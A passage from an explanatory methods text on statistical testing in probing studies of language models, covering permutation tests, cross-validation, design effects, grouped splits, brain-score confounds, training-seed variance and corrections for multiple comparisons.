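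Adding the 1 is valid because p-values and Type I error rates concern only the case in which the null hypothesis is true, and T_obs then belongs with the shuffled scores. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) summarises an objection by the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso. They correctly point out that if the null hypothesis is false, T_obs comes from a different distribution, so there is no reason to pool it with the shuffled scores. The formula is still slightly too cautious, because random shuffling can produce the same arrangement twice. Phipson and Smyth calculate that with only 1,000 possible other scores, a p-value of 0.05 comes out about 2% too high in relative terms. A few hundred words have so many arrangements that the overestimate makes no difference.

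### How small a p-value can be

Because of the added 1, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). A researcher needs at least 19 shuffles to reach 0.05 and 999 to reach 0.001. A p-value at this minimum means that no shuffled score was as high as the real one. It doesn't measure how far the real score exceeded them, so it can't be used to compare strong results.

Very small datasets also limit how low a p-value can be. The labels for four nouns and four verbs can be arranged in only 70 ways, so the p-value can't be below 1/70, or about 0.014, however often the researcher shuffles them. If swapping the two class names leaves the score unchanged, the lowest possible p-value doubles.

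The number of shuffles also affects the precision of the p-value. If an unlimited number would give a p-value of 0.04, 200 shuffles will typically give one between about 0.03 and 0.06, so two researchers with identical data could reach opposite verdicts at the 5% level. With 10,000 shuffles, the typical error shrinks to about 0.002.

### What exchangeability requires

The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labels doesn't change the distribution of the data if the null hypothesis is true. Phipson and Smyth state that this holds if the observations are independent and identically distributed under the null hypothesis. A sample of one word from each of 300 unrelated sentences comes close to meeting this condition.

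Words in running text are not independent of their neighbours. Adjectives tend to precede nouns, and neighbouring words have similar representations because BERT mixes information between them. Shuffling tags one word at a time destroys the order of the tags but keeps the similarity between neighbouring representations, so the shuffled data differ from the real data even if the representations carry no information about the tags. When examples come in groups, researchers need to shuffle in a way that takes the groups into account, as Wadduwage and colleagues do with cells from the same patient.

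### Why cross-validation needs its own test

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation instead of a single held-out set. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the words into ten parts, train a probe on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set once. No probe is tested on words it was trained on, so the average score is a reasonable estimate of accuracy. But any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine parts, and each word helps to train the probes that classify words in the other parts. The errors are therefore not independent, although the binomial formula assumes they are.

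Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014), in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, measured the effect. They generated datasets of 30, 50 or 100 items with random features and random labels, 10,000 datasets for each setting, and trained a linear classifier on each. Any significant result was therefore a Type I error. At a nominal level of 5%, they found these error rates:

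| Cross-validation scheme | Binomial test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (each item is its own test set) | 8–10% | 4% |
| Ten folds, repeated 10 times | 7% | 5% |
| Five folds, repeated 10 times | 4–5% | 5% |
| Two folds, repeated 10 times | 0–1% | 5% |

The binomial test was too lenient at the top of the table and far too strict at the bottom. Noirhomme and colleagues suggest that dependence between items makes the accuracies vary more than the formula allows, while averaging over repeated splits makes them vary less. The permutation test was accurate throughout because each set of shuffled labels went through the same cross-validation as the real labels.

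The binomial test's error rate also depended on the number of features. With 100 items, leave-one-out cross-validation and a linear support vector machine, it was 13% for 40 features and 2% for 10,000. The rate was 8% for 400 features and 6% for 1,000, and BERT's 768 activations fall between these two settings. Real activations are correlated with each other, so their error rates would differ from these figures, which makes it hard to know in advance whether the binomial test will give too many false positives or too few.

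Combrisson and Jerbi reached a milder conclusion because, in their simulations with Gaussian noise, the binomial formula and permutation tests gave reasonably close thresholds, with the permutation thresholds slightly stricter for small samples. They accept, citing Noirhomme and colleagues, that the deviations can be significant with fewer than about 100 items, and they suggest checking the binomial formula against a permutation test on part of the data. The two findings are compatible because the size of the error depends on the classifier, the features and the folds.

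The choice of test can change which results count as significant. Noirhomme and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 16 patients with severe brain damage, whose doctors wanted to know whether they could follow instructions. Three patients' results were significant by the binomial test, but only one of those was also significant by the permutation test. In a study of Parkinson's disease, the binomial test was instead too strict. One classifier distinguished patients from healthy people with 62% accuracy, which was significant by the permutation test but below the binomial threshold of 66%.

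Counting folds or repetitions as trials is another mistake. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* describes simulations in which a binomial test on the results of 15 test sets rejected the null hypothesis in none of 1,000 random datasets. When the researchers tested each block of data ten times and counted every repetition as a trial, the test greatly overstated significance.

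The ordinary t-test fails for a similar reason. A researcher might take the accuracies from k folds, with mean m and standard deviation s, and compute

t = (m − chance) / (s / √k)

This treats the k accuracies as independent. A description of the statistics package correctR on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, traces the warning to Thomas Dietterich, who found in 1998 that the standard t-test underestimates the variance of such scores and so makes many Type I errors. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed estimates of the variance that take the choice of training set into account. The correction now in common use, from the 2003 version of their work, replaces s²/k with

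(1/k + n_test / n_train) × s²

For ten folds, 1/k is 0.1 and n_test/n_train is 1/9, so the correction more than doubles the estimated variance. If the correction is accurate, the ordinary one-sided t-test at the 5% level has a true error rate of about 12%. With 100 random splits, each holding out a tenth of the data, the rate rises to about 32%. Additional splits make the ordinary test worse because they shrink its estimate of the standard error without adding new words. The correction is an approximation designed for repeated random splits.

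Even with a valid test, a cross-validated accuracy from a small sample is imprecise. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) reports that in neuroimaging data, such an estimate had a 5% chance of being at least 10% above the true accuracy. Studies of part of speech can usually avoid these difficulties, because the Penn Treebank is large enough to set aside thousands of words for testing. Noirhomme and colleagues point out that the binomial test is valid on an independent test set.

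### Comparing two probes

Testing two layers separately against chance does not show whether one scores better than the other. Hackett and colleagues report that one network, with an AUC of 0.603 and a p-value of 0.018, "significantly" outperformed another, with an AUC of 0.497 and a p-value of 0.273. Each p-value comes from comparing a network's score with its own scores on shuffled labels, so neither tests the difference between the two networks.

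For right and wrong answers on the same held-out words, the standard choice is McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. It ignores the words on which both probes are right or both are wrong. Let b be the number of words that only the first probe gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the two probes are equally accurate, each of these b + c words is equally likely to favour either, so b follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. For large counts, researchers often compare

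(b − c)² / (b + c)

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

Suppose probes on layers 6 and 12 of BERT get 970 and 961 of the same 1,000 words right, close to the accuracies that Liu and colleagues reported. If only the layer 6 probe is right on 25 words and only the layer 12 probe is right on 16, the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.21. If those counts are 10 and 1, it is about 0.012. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to tell whether the difference is significant.

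The two networks in the emerald study got 21 and 18 of 37 stones right with this probe. Even if all the disagreements favoured the first network, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. AUC uses more of the information in the probes' outputs than accuracy does, so a paired test on AUC might be more sensitive, but the researchers did not report one. McNemar's test compares two probes that are already trained, so it does not measure how much the result would change with different training words.

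### What shuffled labels cannot rule out

If layer 6 recorded only the ending of each noun or verb, and a probe could guess the word class from the ending 70% of the time, the probe would get about 700 of 1,000 held-out words right. With shuffled tags, it would get about 500 right, give or take 16. No shuffle would come near 700, so the p-value would be 1/(B + 1) for any number of shuffles B.

The researcher can reject independence between the tags and the activations, but this doesn't show that the layer encodes word class separately from word endings. Shuffling the tags breaks their connection to the activations and to every other property of the word, including its ending. The shuffled probes therefore can't use endings either, so their low scores don't show what the real probe used.

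*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. Zhao assembled 636 short sentences, mostly in the first person. Each has a score from −5 to 5 and belongs to one of seven tiers, which run from "Collapse" (despair and self-blame) to "Unity" (compassion and peace). Zhao probed five representations, four from models built to represent whole sentences and one from layer 24 of a chat model. The main measures were R² for the scores and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the tiers, both averaged over 20 random splits into training and test sentences.

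For the permutation tests, Zhao shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the full procedure on the same 20 splits, which avoids the problem of overlapping training sets. The p-value formula includes the added 1. All five representations had a p-value of 0.00498 for both the scores and the tiers.

That p-value is 1/201, the smallest that 200 shuffles allow. Zhao wrote that the consistency of these results across representations suggests "robust geometric organization rather than model-specific effects". The identical p-values are weak support for this, because they show only that no shuffle matched the real score in any of the ten tests. They do not reflect how much R² varied across these tests, from 0.632 to 0.791.

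The tests convincingly rule out luck. Zhao also presents them as a way to distinguish genuine alignment from "spurious correlations", but they can do this only for correlations that arise by chance. The sentences also differ systematically in other ways. Zhao notes that the higher tiers may use more reflective or contemplative phrasing. A baseline called TF-IDF, which represents a sentence only by its words and word pairs, reached an R² of 0.444 and put 47.3% of sentences in the right tier. Zhao did not report a permutation test for it, but with an R² that high its p-value would almost certainly have been 0.00498 too, and that would not show that word counts encode states of mind.

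Zhao grants that word use partly tracks the scores, and argues that the models' much better results show that they capture something more. They probably do, but it need not be states of mind. TF-IDF treats "peace" and "calm" as unrelated, so a probe that has seen only one of them in training learns nothing about the other. Language models give related words similar vectors, which would help a probe make better use of the same cue in word choice. The probe might also be detecting how pleasant a sentence is in general. Zhao intended the tiers to capture more than emotional tone, but did not test whether tone alone could produce the scores.

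Another of the study's controls has the same limitation. Zhao removed from each representation the direction the probe used to predict the scores, and R² for the best representation fell from 0.791 to 0.499. Removing a direction learned from shuffled scores left it at 0.789. The first direction therefore carries information related to the scores, but a direction for emotional tone would produce the same contrast. To distinguish tone from state of mind, a researcher would need sentences in which they conflict, such as a cheerful boast or a sad but compassionate remark.

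## How many independent observations does a probing study have?

The tests described so far count every held-out word as a separate piece of evidence. This is reasonable if each word comes from a different, unrelated sentence, but few probing datasets are built that way. A thousand words of running text include "the" dozens of times. BERT gives these occurrences similar vectors at layer 6, so a probe tends to assign them all the same tag. Because they also share a correct tag, the probe will usually get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, and each occurrence after the first adds little evidence.

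Sentences that a program generated from one template are not independent observations, because they share their structure and most of their words. Sentences from one document share a topic and an author. A speech model may produce 50 vectors, or frames, per second, so a one-minute recording of one speaker yields 3,000 vectors from the same voice, accent and microphone.

Groups like these can cause Type I errors in two ways. They make a probe's score vary more than the statistical test assumes, so an uninformative probe scores far from chance more often. And if a group has members in both the training and the test set, the probe can beat chance just by identifying the group.

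### The design effect

Suppose a researcher tests a noun-verb probe on 1,000 tokens that come from 50 word types, 20 tokens each, and none of the 50 types occurred in training. Let r be the correlation between getting one token right and getting another token of the same type right. If each result has variance σ², the sum of m results from one type has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

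The factor in brackets is called the design effect. The term comes from survey statistics, where interviewers often question several people in the same household or on the same street. With m = 20 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 1,000 / 6.7 ≈ 149 independent ones.

For a probe that is guessing, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if accuracy is below 46.9% or above 53.1%. The true standard error is 4.1 points, so these limits are 0.76 standard errors from chance instead of 1.96, and the probe's accuracy will fall outside them about 45% of the time.

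Collecting more tokens of the same words makes the test worse, as this table shows for r = 0.3:

| Tokens | Word types | Design effect | Effective observations | Actual error rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.3 | 769 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.7 | 149 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 30.7 | 163 | 72% |

With 50 word types, the effective number of observations cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many tokens of those types the researcher adds. Adding new word types increases the effective number much more than adding tokens of the same types.

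The value 0.3 is an illustration, and researchers can estimate r from their own results. Because group sizes in real text are very unequal, m should be the size of the group that the average token belongs to, Σm²/Σm, which a few frequent words can make very large. If one word supplies 500 of the 1,000 tokens and the other 500 tokens are all different words, the design effect at r = 0.3 is about 76, which leaves only 13 effective observations. A simple solution is to compute the accuracy for each word type and run the test on those averages, so that every type counts once.

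### Clark's argument about words

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark made a closely related point about what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psychologists often showed many people the same short list of words and tested only whether the result would hold for other people. Suppose participants read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, and the analysis treats each participant as one observation. A significant result then supports the claim that other people would also read these nouns faster than these verbs, but not a claim about nouns and verbs in general, because these 20 nouns might happen to be shorter or more familiar.

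Clark argued that researchers who want to generalise to a language should treat their words as a random sample too. He recommended a statistic that combines F₁, the usual F statistic computed over participants, with F₂, the same statistic computed over words:

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 12 and F₂ is 5, both exceed the significance threshold, which is a little above 4 in a typical experiment of this kind, but min F′ is only 3.5. The experiment therefore does not establish a difference that would hold for new people and new words together. Psychologists now usually fit mixed-effects models instead, which estimate variation between participants and between words at the same time.

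In a probing study, the network takes the place of the participants, so Clark's argument applies to both the words and the network. Most studies use only one network.

### Splitting and shuffling by group

Splitting groups between the training and test sets can cause even more false positives than a large design effect. Suppose the researcher flips a coin for each of the 50 word types and labels all its tokens "noun" or "verb" accordingly. If tokens are split at random, nearly every held-out token will share its word type with tokens in the training set. A probe that can recognise the 50 words will memorise their labels and score close to 100%. If a permutation test then shuffles the labels one token at a time, probes trained on the shuffled labels will score about 50%, so the test will reject the null hypothesis almost every time, although the original labels are random.

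The remedy is to put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The probe then has to classify words that were not in the training set, and with coin-flip labels its accuracy will average 50%.

The permutation test also has to keep the groups intact. When all tokens of a type share a label, the researcher shuffles the 50 labels among the 50 types and gives each type's new label to all its tokens. Otherwise, the test would underestimate how much scores vary by chance. A study of two dialects with five speakers each has only 252 ways to assign the dialects to speakers, so its p-value can't fall below about 0.004, even if the recordings contain a million frames.

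When the label varies within a group, as it does for "book", the researcher can shuffle labels among the tokens of each word. Every word keeps its own proportion of noun and verb uses, so recognising the word helps a probe as much on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. The shuffle therefore tests the confound hypothesis for word identity, by checking whether the layer distinguishes uses of the same word. Dependence between neighbouring tokens can still be a problem.

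Each token belongs to several groups, such as its word type, sentence and document. Because BERT mixes information between the words of a sentence, researchers should at least avoid splitting a sentence between the training and test sets. Whether they should also hold out word types depends on what they want to claim. The 96.95% accuracy that Liu and colleagues' probe reached at layer 6 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new Penn Treebank text, where most words also appear in the training data. To claim that the layer encodes word class in a general form, researchers would need to test the probe on words it wasn't trained on.

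### When grouped splits change little

Two probing papers from 2026 compared grouped and ungrouped splits and found little difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and sometimes replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. They trained linear probes to distinguish the corrupted contexts from the clean ones. With ordinary cross-validation, the probes' AUROC (called AUC in the previous section) was above 0.98 for all five models. When the researchers kept all versions of a problem in the same fold, AUROC changed by at most 0.003 and rose for four of the five models.

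The design of the dataset explains much of this. Every problem appeared in both a clean and a corrupted version, so recognising the problem did not give away the label. The scores also had little room to rise, since AUROC cannot exceed 1. The groups may also have been too narrow. Twelve templates generated all 500 problems, so problems with the same wording but different numbers probably still appeared on both sides of the split. A more demanding check trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on a fifth. AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and every held-out kind of error, which is better evidence that the probes had not just learned the surface signs of particular errors.

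In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a model's written reasoning and had the model continue from there. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google language model, to predict whether it would ignore the error, correct it or carry it through to a wrong answer. One question could yield up to 15 continuations, so they kept all continuations of a question in the same cross-validation fold. Ignoring this grouping changed the results by at most 2 percentage points.

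The 21,238 continuations came from 7,691 questions, an average of fewer than three per question. With equal groups and a within-question correlation of r = 0.3, the design effect would be only about 1.5. But questions on the same subject were also related, and grouping by question did not keep them together in the training or test set. The share of continuations that carried the error through ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. In another set of tasks, it ranged from 16.2% to 96.8%. A probe that recognised only the subject or task could therefore have beaten the majority baseline. Measuring how much this contributed would require holding out whole subjects and tasks.

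Grouped splits matter most when groups are large and their members tend to share a label. A small change in the probe's score after grouping is reassuring only if the researcher chose the groups within which labels cluster.

### Predicting brain recordings from language models

The choice of split mattered much more in research on language models and the brain. In these studies, people read or listen to a text while researchers record their brain activity. A language model processes the same text, and a regression predicts the recordings from the model's activations. How well the regression predicts held-out recordings is often called the model's brain score.

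In an influential 2021 study, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared the brain scores of 43 models on three datasets. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, scored highest, and models that were better at predicting words tended to have higher scores. The researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. They had split the data at random, without keeping neighbouring recordings together.

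Brain recordings are autocorrelated, meaning each measurement resembles those just before and after it, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. In the Pereira dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, and each sentence has one brain image. A random split might put a passage's second sentence in the test set and its first and third in the training set. Any model that gives neighbouring sentences similar vectors can then predict the second image from the other two.

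In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a predictor called OASM that used only each sentence's passage and its position there, with no information about the words. They gave each sentence a row in a table, with a 1 in its own column and zeros elsewhere. They then blurred the 1s across neighbouring sentences of the same passage, so that vectors overlapped within a passage but not between passages.

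With shuffled splits, OASM outperformed GPT2-XL in both experiments in the Pereira dataset (384 and 243 sentences). It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. When Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's 48 layers nearly reversed. Early and late layers had scored best with shuffled splits, but middle layers scored best with held-out passages, so a researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would have picked the wrong one. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

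That paper covered all three datasets but focused on Pereira. The team compared many more models on the three datasets in a 2025 preprint, which appeared in *Nature Communications* the next year as Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL was never significantly better than OASM:

| Dataset | Recordings | Participants | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that OASM also explained | Where GPT2-XL added significantly to OASM |
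|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI, reading short passages | 10 | Over 80% | About 20% of voxels |
| Fedorenko | Electrodes on the brain, reading single sentences | 5 | Over 50% | About 30% of electrodes |
| Blank | fMRI, listening to stories | 5 | Nearly 100% | No regions |

With contiguous splits, which hold out whole passages, sentences or stories, OASM's score is zero by construction. GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed significantly above zero, so its activations do help to predict the recordings. Among models that take context into account, better next-word prediction correlated significantly with a higher brain score in 6 of 12 analyses with shuffled splits, but the correlation was no longer significant with contiguous splits.

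Contiguous splits did not remove every confound. Copies of GPT2-XL with random weights still predicted the recordings. Some researchers had taken such predictions as a sign that the architecture itself is brain-like. In the Pereira data, Feghhi and colleagues found that a sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted the recordings better than any combination of features that included the untrained network. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what the untrained network explained in each dataset. No split can remove these confounds, because they are present in both the training and the test set.

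Autocorrelation may not be the only reason that scores fall when whole passages are held out. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) reported a score of about 0.35 when they split the data by sentence and 0.10 when they split it by passage. They noted that the regression may also generalise less well to new topics. Information carried over from earlier sentences in the model's vectors was probably not the main cause, because the score was still about 0.26 when the model processed each sentence alone. Hadidi and colleagues respond to the point about topics by noting that the Pereira data include several passages on each topic, so researchers can hold out whole passages and still train on every topic. The success of OASM, which has no access to topics, is also hard to explain without autocorrelation.

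The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025) and called it "unequivocally correct" about certain methodological missteps. He was mainly concerned that readers would apply the criticism to the whole field. He listed many studies that had used contiguous splits, and noted that studies with larger samples and longer stories had also found a link between next-word prediction and brain scores. The published version limits its conclusions to the three datasets. Its survey included 28 studies that used other data, and found shuffled splits in only one of them. Only one of the eight studies it identified as using shuffled splits clearly reported this, which makes the problem hard for readers to detect.

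*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that these findings, if correct, undermine the claim that current brain scores reveal a shared mechanism. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed brain recordings from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* in nine runs of about ten minutes. They adopted the remedy of holding out one whole run at a time. Versions of BERT still predicted activity in many brain regions in all three languages. But they did not consistently do better than fastText, which ignores context, and deeper layers did not match higher stages of processing in the brain.

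Yang and colleagues tested significance across participants, who are independent of each other. All of them heard the same book, though, so Clark's objection applies. The tests support a claim about other listeners to *The Little Prince*, but the claim that the result holds for other stories depends on other studies.

### Tests that shuffle individual words

A study can split its data correctly and still use a test that assumes independence. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, predicted magnetic recordings of brain activity from people reading *Harry Potter*, one word every half second. They divided the recordings into ten continuous chunks for cross-validation because neighbouring measurements are correlated. They compared GPT-2 XL with versions further trained on social or physical reasoning. For each sensor and time window, the test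 statistic was the difference between the two models' correlations with the recordings. To obtain p-values, they shuffled the responses to individual words 10,000 times, which treats those responses as independent.

Shuffling single words destroys the autocorrelation, so the shuffled scores vary too little. In a simple model in which dependence fades steadily over time, the variance of a correlation between two unrelated series is larger than the shuffles suggest by a factor of about

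(1 + ab) / (1 − ab)

Here a is the correlation between neighbouring values in the recordings, and b is the same correlation for the difference between the two models' predictions. If both are 0.5, the variance is 1.7 times too small in the shuffled data, and a one-sided test at the 5% level has an error rate of about 10%. If both are 0.8, the error rate is about 22%. Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran, but such corrections work only if each p-value is valid. Their p-values are probably too small, by an amount that depends on how similar the responses to neighbouring words are. The shuffles also simulate neither model predicting the brain at all, which is not quite the same as both predicting it equally well.

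One alternative suggested in *Open reviews* is to rotate the recordings by a random amount, moving the end to the beginning, so that each word is paired with the response to some distant word. Another is to shuffle long blocks of data. Both keep neighbouring measurements together except where the pieces join.

Feghhi and colleagues criticized shuffled splits, but their own tests have a similar weakness. To check whether the untrained network improved predictions for any voxel, they used a t-test that treated the 384 or 243 sentences as independent. Dependence between sentences would tend to produce too many significant voxels. This is less of a concern here because it works against their conclusion that the network adds nothing. Even so, only 1.83% and 1.33% of voxels were significant at the 5% level, and none were after correction for multiple tests.

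### One network is a sample of one

A probing study has a sample of networks as well as a sample of words, sentences or recordings, and the sample of networks is usually of size one. The BERT that Google released came from one training run, with one set of random starting weights and one ordering of the training text. Another run of the same program would have produced a different network.

If the claim is about the released network, this doesn't matter. The network is fixed, many people use exactly that file, and only the words need to be a sample. But researchers often write about BERT as a type of model, or attribute a result to its training objective. Such claims are about all the networks that the same recipe could have produced. The variance of an average accuracy over S training runs and n independent words is then roughly

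σ²_run / S + σ²_word / n

With one network, S is 1, and testing more words does not change the first term. The researcher also cannot estimate that term from a single run.

Suppose that probe accuracy at layer 6 is about 97% and varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. A researcher probes two networks trained with the same recipe, each on its own 100,000 independent words. In a test that accounts only for variation between words, a difference of 0.15 points is significant at the 5% level. Two runs of the same recipe will differ by at least that much about 73% of the time. When the result is significant, the two networks usually do differ in accuracy. But if the second network had been trained with a new objective, the researcher could easily have credited the objective with a difference that was due to the random seed.

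If a study tests only one untrained network, its conclusion can depend on the random seed. Feghhi and colleagues created ten untrained copies of GPT2-XL, each with different random weights, and found which layer of each copy best predicted the brain recordings. In the first Pereira experiment, the best layer was the input layer for six copies, layer 1 for three and layer 19 for one.

Testing several models adds independent observations only to the extent that the models are separate. Goel and colleagues list five models, but two are the same network with extended reasoning switched on or off, so the list covers four sets of weights.

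To make this variation measurable for BERT, Thibault Sellam, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 networks with the architecture of BERT-base and similar training settings. The networks differ in their initial weights and in the order of their training data. The team also proposed a method called the multi-bootstrap, which resamples networks and test examples together. For part of speech at layer 6, it works as follows:

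1. Train a probe on layer 6 of each of the 25 networks, and record which held-out words it gets right. This gives a table with 25 rows and one column per word.
2. Draw 25 rows at random with replacement, so that some networks appear twice and others not at all. Draw the columns in the same way.
3. Average the entries where the chosen rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The spread of the averages is an estimate of the uncertainty from both sources.

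To compare layers 6 and 12, the researcher fills the table with the differences between the two probes' results. If the words come in groups, step 2 should draw whole groups, because drawing single words would ignore the design effect. The method is analogous to Clark's proposal, with training runs in place of participants. Like any bootstrap, it is unreliable with only a few runs, because they give a poor estimate of how much runs vary.

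The 25 networks share an architecture and a training corpus, so even a result that holds for all of them supports a claim only about networks with that architecture and corpus. Repeating the training run of the largest language models just to measure this variation would be too expensive. A researcher who probes one of these models can generalise to new sentences, but has no statistical basis for generalising to other networks that the same training procedure could produce.

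## What happens when many layers, neurons or features are tested?

A researcher who wants to know where BERT encodes part of speech will usually run many tests. BERT-base has 13 layers, counting the input layer, each with 768 activations that are often called neurons. It also has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Even if each test has a Type I error rate of 5%, testing all of these will probably produce false positives.

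Suppose that all m null hypotheses are true and the researcher tests each at level a. One test avoids an error with probability 1 − a. If the tests are independent, all of them avoid an error with probability (1 − a)^m, so the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one Type I error, is

FWER = 1 − (1 − a)^m

If none of the tested components encodes the feature and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 49% for 13 layers and over 99.9% for 144 attention heads. The expected number of false positives is the number of tests times the significance level, which is 0.65 for the layers, 7.2 for the heads and about 500 for the 9,984 neurons in all 13 layers.

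Test results from the layers of one network are not independent, because each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below and researchers usually score all the probes on the same words. If the test statistics are normally distributed and every two layers have a correlation of 0.5, the family-wise error rate for 13 one-sided tests falls to about 28%. At a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 12%. But the expected number of false positives is still 0.65, so fewer searches produce any, and those that do produce more of them. At a correlation of 0.9, they produce more than five on average. A run of neighbouring layers that all reach significance is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent significant results.

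### The dead salmon

A well-known warning about multiple tests comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They tested each of 8,064 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, for a difference in signal between the photographs and rest. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, several of them in a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. After correction for the number of tests, none were significant, even at a threshold of 0.25.

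By chance, 8,064 tests at that level should produce about eight false positives. Finding 16 is not very surprising, because the researchers had smoothed the images, a usual step that makes neighbouring voxels correlated. They also did not correct for autocorrelation over time.

The salmon mattered because many published studies used the same uncorrected thresholds. In a journal article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 relevant studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage*, of which 74% had corrected for multiple tests. Many researchers relied instead on a strict fixed level such as 0.001 and a minimum cluster size. The article objects that they used the same cutoffs for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000, so a reader could not tell how many false positives to expect. (A 2025 paper on the interpretability of AI systems takes its title from the salmon, and the next section discusses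 it.)

### Four corrections applied to six layers

Suppose a researcher tests whether each of six BERT layers distinguishes noun and verb uses of the same word, using a permutation test that shuffles the tags among each word's tokens. The invented p-values are 0.001 for layer 6, 0.008 for layer 8, 0.012 for layer 10, 0.021 for layer 12, 0.045 for layer 4 and 0.300 for layer 2. Without correction for multiple testing, five layers are significant at the 5% level.

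The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with a/m, here 0.05/6 or about 0.0083. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most m × a/m = a, even if the tests depend on each other.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
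2. Compare the smallest with a/m, the next with a/(m − 1), the next with a/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and reject only the hypotheses before it.

To see why this works, suppose that m₀ of the hypotheses are true. When the procedure first reaches one of them, all m₀ are still unrejected, so its threshold is at most a/m₀. The chance that any of their m₀ p-values is that small is at most m₀ × a/m₀ = a.

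The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. If R is the number of rejections and V the number of false ones, this rate is the expected value of V/R, counted as zero when there are no rejections. To keep it at or below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × q/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no higher than its threshold, and reject that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

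The table shows each threshold, with a and q both set to 0.05.

| Layer | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.0083, reject | 0.0083, reject | 0.0083, reject |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.0083, reject | 0.0100, reject | 0.0167, reject |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125, reject | 0.0250, reject |
| 12 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333, reject |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
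| 2 | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Benjamini-Hochberg can reject a hypothesis whose p-value is above its own threshold. If the p-values for layers 10 and 12 had been 0.028 and 0.030, layer 10 would have been above its threshold of 0.025, but the procedure would have rejected both hypotheses because layer 12 was below its threshold of 0.0333. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. To keep the guarantee under arbitrary dependence, the researcher has to divide q by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, which is 2.45 for six tests.

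If all the null hypotheses are true, every rejection is false, so the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal. They differ when some of the null hypotheses are false. A researcher who wants to claim that layer 10 in particular encodes a feature should control the family-wise error rate. Someone screening thousands of neurons for later study can usually control the false discovery rate instead, and accept that one in twenty of the selected neurons is a false positive.

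The maximum-statistic permutation test controls the family-wise error rate and makes use of the correlation between layers. It needs the scores from each shuffle, not just the six p-values:

1. Shuffle the tags once, and use the same shuffled tags for all six layers.
2. Retrain and score the six probes, and record only the highest of the six scores.
3. Repeat B times to obtain B maxima.
4. For each layer, compute p = (1 + number of maxima ≥ the layer's real score) / (B + 1), and compare it with a.

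If scores at some layers vary more than at others, the researcher should standardise them first, or the noisiest layer will dominate the maxima.

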